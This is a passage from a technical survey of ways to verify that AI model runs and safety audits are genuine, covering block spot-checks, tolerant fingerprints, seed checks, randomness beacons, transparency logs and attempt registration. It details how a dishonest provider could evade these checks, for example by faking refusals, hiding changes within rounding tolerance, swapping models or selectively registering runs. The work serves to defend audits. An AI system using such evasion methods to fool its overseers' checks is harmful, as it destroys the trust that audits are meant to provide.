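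Picking blocks at random also doesn't show when the run took place, because saved values from an old run will pass. A verifier who needs a new run should send new inputs first, receive the hashes, and only then select the blocks.

### What AFTUNE costs

Jin and colleagues measured the following costs with blocks of four layers and, for training, eight steps:

| Task | Time without AFTUNE | Time with AFTUNE | Data to store | Time per check in the TEE |
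|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on 2,048 examples | 62.8 s | 76.1 s | 146 GB | 48.2 s |
| Fine-tuning Qwen3-14B on 2,048 examples | 114.9 s | 134.9 s | 206 GB | 77.5 s |
| One request to Llama-3.1-8B | 0.341 s | 0.355 s | 0.84 MB | 12.5 s |
| One request to Qwen3-14B | 0.339 s | 0.363 s | 0.88 MB | 27.0 s |

Before a training check, the provider needs up to 15 more seconds for Llama and 28 more for Qwen to reconstruct the block's starting state. The requests took only about a third of a second, so longer answers would need more storage.

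Fine-tuning ViT-Large, a small image model, took 31 times as long when everything ran inside a TEE. The larger language models didn't fit into the 16 gigabytes of protected memory, whereas AFTUNE has to load only one block at a time.

### How many blocks to check

The formula for random challenges to single answers applies to blocks too. If a share $f$ of them is false and the verifier checks $k$ at random, it finds at least one false block with probability

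$$1 - (1 - f)^k$$

If 5% of the blocks are false, the probability that 60 random checks find at least one of them is $1 - 0.95^{60} \approx 0.95$. The total number of blocks hardly matters as long as it is much larger than 60.

A single false block is far harder to find. If only one of 1,000 blocks is false, checking 60 different blocks gives a 6% chance of finding it, and a 95% chance requires checking 950.

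How many blocks a provider must falsify depends on its motive. A provider that wants to save money by running a smaller model has to falsify nearly every block, so almost any check exposes it. A provider that wants to change an answer may need to falsify only one. For example, it can compute seven of eight blocks honestly and replace the output of the last one with values that lead to a refusal.

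To change a test score, the provider has to falsify many answers. Suppose a model refuses 900 of 1,000 dangerous requests and the provider wants to report 960. It needs 60 false answers, each with at least one false block. With eight blocks per answer, at least 60 of the 8,000 blocks are false, or 0.75%, and the verifier needs about 400 random checks for a 95% chance of finding one. At 12.5 seconds per check, this takes 83 minutes in one TEE, and several TEEs can share the work.

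Jin and colleagues calculated detection rates for fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on 2,048 examples. The figures come from a sampling formula rather than from experiments with cheating providers:

| What the provider does | Share of blocks checked | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| Skips half of the training steps | 5% | 99.3% |
| Skips a quarter of the training steps | 5% | 87.3% |
| Replaces all layers during one step | 20% | 87.3% |
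| Poisons 10% of the training examples | 20% | 35.9% |
| Poisons 10% of the training examples | 10%, all of them blocks that receive training examples | 97.8% |
| Alters 10% of the weights | 50% | 50.0% |

In the last row, the altered weights fit into a single block, so the chance of detection equals the share of blocks checked. With blocks of two layers instead of four, the same change affects two blocks, and the chance rises to 74.9%. Smaller blocks therefore make cheating easier to find but require more hashing and storage.

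The two rows on poisoned examples show how much a verifier gains by knowing which blocks to check. Poisoned examples enter the model at its first layers, which contain so few blocks that a verifier checking 10% of the model's blocks can cover most of them. The provider must not learn which blocks the verifier tends to check. Jin and colleagues recommend checking only after training has finished, because a provider that sees the first checks during the run can move its changes to blocks the verifier seems to ignore.

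The formula also assumes that the provider gets only one attempt. In Song's design, a hash of the provider's own commitments selects the samples, so that anyone can verify the selection later. The provider can then try new commitments until the hash picks only honest parts. If it can make $A$ attempts, its chance of success is at most

$$A\,(1 - f)^k$$

To keep the chance of missing false work below $2^{-40}$ after $2^{64}$ attempts, Song needs 105 samples for each of three kinds of computation if half of the work is false, and 691 if a tenth is. Only 40 and 264 would be needed if a verifier chose the samples after a single commitment. By default, Song guarantees detection only when at least half of the work is false, so a provider can falsify slightly less than half without breaking the rules.

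A verifier can also check the chosen parts without a TEE. In *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), the provider commits to the intermediate values and produces cryptographic proofs for the selected parts only. In one run, committing to 163 chunks and proving five of them took 21 minutes, and the verifier checked the proof on an ordinary processor in 46 seconds without the weights. However, running the model in the integer arithmetic that the proofs require took 13.5 hours. If a single chunk is false, checking five of the 163 finds it only 3% of the time.

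### Why honest machines disagree

AFTUNE's tolerance $\tau$ is necessary because two honest machines can compute slightly different values from the same weights and input. Computers round after each operation, so the order of operations matters. In ordinary double precision,

$$(10^{20} + 1) - 10^{20} = 0, \qquad (10^{20} - 10^{20}) + 1 = 1$$

A GPU adds thousands of numbers in an order that depends on its design, the software, and how many other requests it is handling. *Hawkeye* (2026) notes that the same model with the same input and seed can therefore give different outputs on different GPUs. Outputs can vary even on one machine. When *Seal, Then Sample* repeated 20 inferences, only 16 matched the first run token for token.

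A cryptographic hash doesn't work for comparing values that differ slightly because of rounding, since a difference in the last digit changes the whole hash. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante et al., 2025) introduces a fingerprint that tolerates these differences. For every 32 tokens, the provider records the 128 largest values in the model's last hidden layer, which rounding errors affect least, and compresses them to 258 bytes. The verifier then runs the whole text through its own copy of the model, which is faster than generating the text token by token, and compares the corresponding values with the provider's.

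A computer stores such a number as an exponent, which gives its size, and a mantissa, which gives its digits. Ong and colleagues accept a fingerprint if no more than 38 of the 128 exponents differ and the mantissas are close on average. Honest runs on different GPUs and with different software produced at most 28 mismatches. Changing the system prompt produced at least 67, and using another model produced at least 125. The method made no errors in these experiments. The researchers chose the limits after seeing the results, but the gap between 28 and 67 is wide enough that the exact choice didn't matter. The margin was much narrower when they compared models running at 8-bit and 16-bit precision.

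*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) identifies another weakness. A fingerprint like this shows only that the model could process the text, not that the model wrote it. A provider can have a cheap model write the answer, run the expensive model over that text, and send the correct fingerprint. Ong and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem.

Karvonen and colleagues therefore also check how the model chose each token. The provider and the verifier use the same seed, which determines a random number $g_i$ for every possible next token $i$. If the model gives token $i$ the score $\ell_i$, and $T$ is the temperature (the setting for how random the output is), the software picks

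$$\hat{t} = \arg\max_i\ (\ell_i + T g_i)$$

The verifier computes $\hat{t}$ itself and compares it with the provider's token $t^*$:

$$\delta = (\ell_{\hat{t}} + T g_{\hat{t}}) - (\ell_{t^*} + T g_{t^*})$$

If the tokens are the same, $\delta = 0$. If rounding changed the choice, the two tokens were almost tied, so $\delta$ is small. A large $\delta$ suggests that the provider used another model or another seed. The verifier averages $\delta$ over many tokens and compares the result with a limit it derived from honest runs.

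In the experiments, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. Within 300 tokens, the method reliably detected a model whose weights had been compressed to 4 bits. Detecting subtler changes took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. The method was less reliable when the verifier had to allow for several types of GPU. For one of the three models, it then couldn't distinguish a temperature of 1.1 from the promised 1.0, although it could when both sides used the same hardware and software.

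This gives a verifier a practical way to test whether an answer is fresh. If the verifier derives the seed from its nonce, as in Sable, an answer that the provider sampled earlier will look like one with the wrong seed. Karvonen and colleagues detected wrong seeds after 100 to 500 tokens. The verifier can't require an exact match because of rounding differences, but these are small compared with the effect of a wrong seed. The verifier still needs the weights, or a TEE that has them.

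### Cheating within the tolerance

Any tolerance leaves a dishonest provider some room to cheat. Jin and colleagues looked for the smallest changes to intermediate values that would alter a model's output, and compared them with ordinary rounding errors. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format that many providers use because it is fast, the sizes of the two overlapped, so no choice of $\tau$ could reject the attacks without also rejecting many honest runs. In 32-bit arithmetic, the rounding errors were 1,000 to 10,000 times smaller and the overlap disappeared.

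The researchers therefore recommend at least 32-bit precision for checking answers. But their default was bfloat16, so the overheads in the table above may be too low for a provider that follows this advice. They add that a provider serving a customer in real time rarely has time to search for a suitable change. A provider does have time in an audit with a deadline of several hours.

More recent work tries to remove the tolerance. *EigenAI* (2026) describes a service that makes its GPUs compute in a fixed way, so a second run gives exactly the same bits and any difference is evidence of an error or cheating. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) shows that exact reproduction may not require special settings. A verifier can reproduce the results of common inference software if it knows enough about the conditions of the original run and the software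 avoids certain operations that run in an unpredictable order. Cankaya used a software emulator to reproduce outputs of several Nvidia GPU types exactly, so the verifier doesn't need the same hardware.

When the verifier recomputes a run exactly, rounding errors are useful evidence because they depend on the hardware and software that produced them. If a provider secretly processed extra requests alongside the audited one, that might have changed the order of additions, and the bits would no longer match. Exact recomputation requires the provider to record the conditions of each run in detail. If the provider can't or won't do this, the verifier has to accept results that match within a tolerance.

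### Checking the model that serves users

Recomputation can confirm that version 1 answered the auditor's questions, but the provider may still use version 2 for its customers.

The remedy is to make the audit part of ordinary traffic. The provider commits to the intermediate values of every answer, and only afterwards does the verifier choose which answers to check. In *IMMACULATE* (2026), the auditor sends requests that look like those of other users and asks for a proof after receiving the response, so the provider has to choose a model for each request before it knows which ones will be challenged. If it used version 2 for 1% of the requests, 299 random challenges would have a 95% chance of detecting it.

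The commitment has to arrive with the answer. Otherwise, the provider could answer with version 2 and run version 1 only for the requests that the auditor challenges. Even then, the provider could run both versions every time, send version 2's answer, and commit to version 1's values for the same text. Song observes that this saves no computing power, so it makes no sense for a provider that wants to cut costs. But a provider may accept the extra cost if it prefers version 2 because it is more popular or refuses fewer requests. The seed check can expose this substitution, since version 1 would often have chosen other words.

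The same procedure helps against cached answers. A provider may skip a run by reusing its answer to a similar question. The verifier knows its own question, so it can compute the hash of the first block's input, which won't match the hash from the earlier run.

These checks depend on the provider not recognising the auditor. A new account that sends 1,000 dangerous requests in an afternoon is easy to spot, and so is a network address that belongs to a regulator. The auditor can spread its requests over many accounts and several weeks, which also helps against a provider that switches to a cheaper model only at busy times. Customers can also challenge answers they have received, which are ordinary traffic by definition. Customers' checks matter most when the provider singles somebody out. A provider that uses version 2 for one customer among 10,000 will pass almost every random check, and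 only that customer is likely to catch it.

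## Public randomness, logs and outside signers

A nonce dates a certificate only for the verifier who generated it, so a regulator who reads the certificate a year later has to trust the auditor's date. The regulator can date the run independently if the certificate contains a public random value that nobody knew before a certain moment and a public log recorded the certificate soon afterwards.

### A random value from a beacon

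A randomness beacon is a service that publishes a new unpredictable value at fixed intervals. One of them, drand, runs on the servers of a group called the League of Entropy. As drand (2023) announced, its quicknet network has produced a value every three seconds since August 23, 2023. According to drand's *Concepts*, the servers produce each value jointly:

1. When they set up the network, the servers generate a key pair together. Everyone learns the public key, but each server gets only a share of the private key, and nobody ever sees the whole.
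2. When round $k$ is due, each server signs the round number with its share and sends this partial signature to the others.
3. Anyone who has partial signatures from enough servers, always more than half, can combine them into one signature $\sigma_k$ and check it with the public key.
4. The random value is the hash of that signature, $b_k = H(\sigma_k)$.

Older drand networks also include the previous round's signature in the message the servers sign. Either way, each round has only one valid signature, so a server can refuse to take part but can't steer the result.

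If the first round was due at $t_1$ and the servers produce a value every $P$ seconds, round $k$ is due at

$$t_k = t_1 + (k - 1)P$$

A certificate that contains $k$ and $b_k$ therefore shows the earliest date it could have been made, and a reader needs only drand's public key to check that date. The Epoch Bell from the IETF draft serves a similar purpose, but whoever holds its single key can issue markers early.

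Cloudflare's *Randomness generation* explains that a group of servers below the required number can neither predict nor influence a value. According to drand's *Security Model*, an attacker who steals enough shares can compute every future value but cannot change any. A provider with this attacker's help could prepare June's certificate in March. The servers can replace their shares from time to time, which makes it harder to steal them one by one. But the public key stays the same, so new shares do not help once an attacker has collected enough old ones.

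Attacks that only cause delay are less serious here. An attacker who knocks half the servers offline may learn a value before everyone else. After an outage, the servers also have to catch up on missed rounds, so the value due at 12:00 might appear at 12:10. But honest servers still don't sign a round before it is due, so nobody knows the value before 12:00.

### What a log entry proves

The log supplies the latest possible date. *RFC 9943*, by Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, defines the standard form of such a log, called SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust). The IETF published it as a proposed standard in 2026. It is written for software supply chains, but the log treats the content of a statement as opaque, so an audit certificate fits too. Someone signs a statement and submits it to the log. The log's operator checks the signature, applies a published registration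 policy, adds the statement, and returns a receipt, which is a signed proof that the statement is in the log. This differs from an AIR receipt, which is a statement about a model's answer.

Most such logs use a Merkle tree. Suppose a log has eight entries, numbered 0 to 7. The operator hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, then hashes those in pairs, until a single hash remains, called the root. To prove that entry 7 is included, the operator supplies three other hashes: $h_6$ for entry 6, $h_{4\text{–}5}$ for entries 4 and 5, and $h_{0\text{–}3}$ for the first four. The reader computes $h_7$ from the entry itself and checks that

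$$H(h_{0\text{–}3},\ H(h_{4\text{–}5},\ H(h_6,\ h_7))) = \text{root}$$

With a million entries, an inclusion proof needs only 20 hashes, or 640 bytes.

A consistency proof shows that the operator has only added entries to the log. Suppose a reader saved the root $h_{0\text{–}3}$ when the log had four entries. The operator now supplies $h_{4\text{–}7}$, and the reader checks that $H(h_{0\text{–}3},\ h_{4\text{–}7})$ equals the current root. If the operator had changed or deleted one of the first four entries, the values wouldn't match. SCITT requires inclusion proofs but leaves consistency proofs optional. Without a consistency proof, a reader has to download the entries and recompute the old root.

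An operator could also keep two versions of the log and show one to the regulator and the other to customers. Every proof would still be correct for its own version. Readers can detect this by comparing roots, and some logs have independent witnesses do this for them. A witness signs a new root only after checking that it extends the last one it signed.

The operator also controls the log's clock. Suppose it adds a certificate at 15:00 but dates it 12:20 to help the provider. A reader who saved the root at 13:00, when the log had 5,000 entries, can tell that the date is false because the certificate is at a later position, such as 5,200.

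Replay is possible even with log receipts. Birkholz and colleagues allow the log's operator to issue a new receipt for a statement already in the log, so a provider could present its March certificate with a June receipt. The reader should rely on the registration time, when the operator first added the statement.

### A run between 12:00 and 12:20

Suppose an auditor has a secret pool of 10,000 questions and tests a provider's model on 1,000 of them in a TEE:

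| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:50 | The log adds a start entry. In it the provider commits to its model, the auditor commits to the pool, and both name the drand round due at 12:00. |
| 12:00 | drand publishes $b$, which determines the 1,000 questions. |
| 12:01 | The auditor sends those questions to the TEE, and the run starts. |
| 12:18 | The run ends, and the TEE signs the score together with $b$ and the hashes of the model, code and questions. |
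| 12:20 | The log adds the certificate. |

A year later, the regulator can tell from $b$ that the TEE signed after 12:00, and from the log that the certificate existed by 12:20. Because $b$ also selected the questions, the run itself falls between the two times:

$$12{:}00 < t_{\text{start}} \le t_{\text{end}} \le t_{\text{sign}} < 12{:}20$$

The first inequality depends on the pool having been secret. If the provider had seen all 10,000 questions, it could have answered them all in March, using ten times the compute of a normal run, and later picked out the answers to the 1,000 that $b$ selected. Outsiders can use the beacon to check the draw, but they still have to trust that the auditor didn't leak the pool. Also using $b$ to seed the model's random sampling removes most of the need for this trust, unless the model always chooses the most likely token.

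The auditor can commit to each question separately, then reveal the 1,000 questions it used and keep the other 9,000 secret. This lets outsiders check the draw without using up the pool.

The start entry has to specify the round in advance. Between 12:00 and 12:20, quicknet publishes 400 values. A provider that knew which questions its model gets wrong, and could choose the round afterwards, would pick the value that selects the easiest questions for that model. If the model gets about half the pool right, this would raise its score by roughly 4.5 percentage points.

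Anyone can copy a beacon value, so the method still depends on who signs. Three designs from 2026 give the signing key to different parties.

### When the operator of the API signs

*AEX* places the signature at a model's API, the interface through which customers' software sends requests. The signer can be the provider, a gateway between the provider and the customer, or a TEE:

1. The customer's software adds a field to its request that asks for a signed record. It can include a nonce, and it specifies which parts of the request the record must cover.
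2. The signer hashes those parts together with the nonce, and hashes the response.
3. It signs both hashes and attaches the record to the response.
4. The customer's software recomputes the hashes from what it sent and received, then checks the signature.

Many services send a response in pieces as the model writes it. The signer then links the pieces $a_1, a_2, \ldots$ in a chain that starts from the request's hash:

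$$c_i = H(c_{i-1},\ H(i,\ a_i))$$

The signer signs the final value, which changes if any piece is missing, altered or reordered. If the signature never arrives, the customer knows that someone cut the response short. A gateway that rewrites a request for a legitimate reason, such as filling in default settings, signs a record that links the old hash to the new one.

The nonce is optional so that existing software keeps working, although the paper strongly recommends one. Without it, the same request always has the same hash, so a reseller could store a signed answer in March and return it in June when somebody repeats the question. The record may contain an issue date and an expiry date, which limit how long a stored answer can be reused. A customer who sends a nonce could build it from the latest drand value and its own random bits, which would also let later readers date the signature.

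A test version of AEX passed all 60 automated tests, and all 100 benchmark runs verified successfully, with median checking times of about 0.5 to 1.5 milliseconds. Everything ran on one machine with a simulator in place of the model, so the results show that the checks are fast but not how AEX behaves with real providers. The record doesn't reveal hidden prompts. AEX is useful against a dishonest reseller but adds little protection against a dishonest provider that signs its own records.

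### When the receiver of an action signs

Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, gives the key to a party on the other side of the exchange. An agent is a model that acts through outside services, for example by sending a payment. The company that runs the agent normally keeps the record of what it did and can alter it. In Figuera's protocol, Sello, the service that receives the agent's call makes the record instead:

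1. The agent presents a signed access token that contains its owner's public encryption key.
2. The service checks the token, then carries out or refuses the action.
3. The service writes down the type of action, hashes of the input and output, the outcome and the time. It encrypts this record for the owner and signs it.
4. The service submits the signed record to a public log with witnesses.
5. The owner searches the log for the hash of the token, checks each record's inclusion proof and signature, and decrypts the contents.

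The company that runs the agent doesn't have the service's key, so it can't forge a record. To deal with stolen keys, Figuera has the owner reject every record signed with a key the service has revoked, if the record entered the log at or after the revocation time. The owner uses the log's time because a thief can write any date in the record itself.

On a laptop, a service took about 0.45 milliseconds to create a 467-byte record, and an owner took about 0.28 milliseconds to check one. The log was a stand-in on the same laptop, so these times do not include network delay.

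Figuera acknowledges that no service issues such records yet and that services have little reason to start. A service can conspire with the company that runs the agent, or sign an old event again as new. To catch repeats, the owner treats two records as one event if they have the same key, token, action and hashes and the same time to the second. But the service writes the time, so it can evade this rule by changing it by one second. A fresh challenge from the owner would prevent this, but the record doesn't contain one.

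An auditor who tests how an agent uses tools could run the tools on its own server and sign every call that arrives. The provider then can't erase the record of a bad action that reached the server. The signatures don't show which model made the call, so the auditor still needs a TEE or a proof to establish that.

### When a TEE signs and outsiders supply the time

*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* concerns a public agency that uses a language model to help score research proposals. Applicants mustn't see the model or the scoring criteria, because they could then write for the model, but an appeals board must be able to check how the agency reached a score. The design has the following steps:

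1. The agency publishes hashes of the approved model, criteria, prompt and software in a transparency log.
2. When a proposal arrives, the agency records a hash of the original file. It also records a hash of a cleaned version, without hidden text that might contain instructions to the model.
3. The TEE attests to the configuration it has loaded, checks the cleaned proposal against the recorded hash, and runs the model.
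4. The TEE gets a signed timestamp from an outside authority. It then signs the hashes, the attestation, the timestamp and the model's output together.
5. The agency adds this signed bundle to an append-only log.

The proposal works as a challenge because nobody could score it before it existed. The applicant knows when it sent the proposal and can see when the bundle was logged, so it knows the run happened between those times. Other readers have to rely on the agency's record of when the proposal arrived.

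The paper analyses six threats but reports no working system or measurements. It acknowledges that attestation doesn't make a score fair, and that the cleaning step may miss new ways of hiding instructions. It also says that the agency would have a conflict of interest if it maintained its own list of approved configurations, and that an independent body would be preferable. The six threats don't include an agency scoring one proposal several times and logging only the bundle it likes best.

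| Signer | What the signature covers | Who can still produce a false record | How a later reader can date it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator of the API | Request and response | The operator | By the signer's own date, or a beacon value in the nonce |
| Service that receives the agent's call | The action and its outcome | The service | By the time of the log entry |
| TEE | Input, configuration and output | Anyone with a stolen chip key | By the outside timestamp and the log entry |

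### Runs that never reach the log

A log records the order of the statements it receives, but it has no record of statements that nobody submits. Birkholz and colleagues note that signers can register some of their statements and hold back others, and they advise readers not to accept a statement without a receipt from a log they trust. This advice does not stop a provider from running a test ten times and registering only the best result, because that result would have a receipt.

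A log search can omit registered results. Figuera points out that an operator who returns only ten of twenty matching records still passes every check on those ten. He suggests that the operator sign a statement that its answer is complete, that readers download the whole log, or that signers use several independent logs. Downloading the whole log is realistic for audits, since 100,000 entries the size of Figuera's records would take up 47 megabytes.

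The withheld runs are a harder problem, and the solution is to make the provider register each run before it can know the outcome:

1. The provider signs a start entry with the attempt number $j$, a commitment to its model, a drand round that is still in the future, and a deadline for the result.
2. The log adds the entry and returns a receipt. The TEE's program refuses to start without it.
3. drand publishes the value for that round, which selects the questions and seeds the sampling.
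4. The provider runs the test and registers the result, which includes a hash of the start entry.
5. If the deadline passes without a result, readers count the attempt as failed.

The log can enforce the numbering. A SCITT registration policy can depend on what the log already contains, so it can reject attempt 8 until attempt 7 has a result or has passed its deadline. Two copies of a program can't both register as attempt 8. The policy itself has to be in the log so readers can see whether the operator has changed it. If every entry for one provider and one test has the same value in the SCITT statement's subject field, readers can find all the attempts together. The count should be per provider rather than per model, because a new commitment to the same weights looks like a different model.

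Suppose the log contains these entries for a test with a pass mark of 96%:

| Attempt | Start entry | Deadline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | Monday, 11:50 | Monday, 12:30 | 95.1%, registered at 12:20 |
| 8 | Tuesday, 11:50 | Tuesday, 12:30 | None |
| 9 | Wednesday, 11:50 | Wednesday, 12:30 | 96.2%, registered at 12:21 |

A customer who sees only the certificate for attempt 9 would think the model passed on the first try, but anyone who reads the log can see that it passed one of three attempts and give the certificate less weight.

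The deadline must leave enough time for one run and a short delay. A second run within the same window gains the provider little, because the beacon value fixes both the questions and the sampling. If drand has an outage, the deadline should count from when the value appears. The log's operator could refuse an honest provider's result and make it look as if the provider had hidden it. SCITT allows the same statement in several logs, so the auditor should accept a result that reaches any of the agreed logs in time.

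### Private runs before registration

None of this stops the provider from running the test privately before it registers an attempt, because it owns the model and the machines and can use any random value in place of drand's. How much the provider gains from a private run depends on the test's questions.

If the tests are secret and new, the provider can practise only on similar ones. Practice helps it estimate its chance of passing but doesn't let it choose the outcome. If the model passes a single run 20% of the time, its chance of passing the registered attempt stays at 20%, however often the provider practises.

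If the questions are public, the provider can adjust the model until it passes reliably and only then register its first attempt. The log will show one attempt and one pass, both genuine. Using a beacon value to draw the questions from a public pool doesn't help, because the provider can train on the whole pool.

The provider can also test versions in private and not register the ones that do badly. To address this, someone else has to decide when a test takes place. A regulator could register a timetable that requires a test of the model in service on the first Monday of each quarter. If the log has no start entry for one of those Mondays, anyone who reads it can see that the provider missed the test. Figuera proposes something similar for agents, in which chosen services publish a signed record every few seconds, whether or not the agent has called them, so that a missing record is suspicious.
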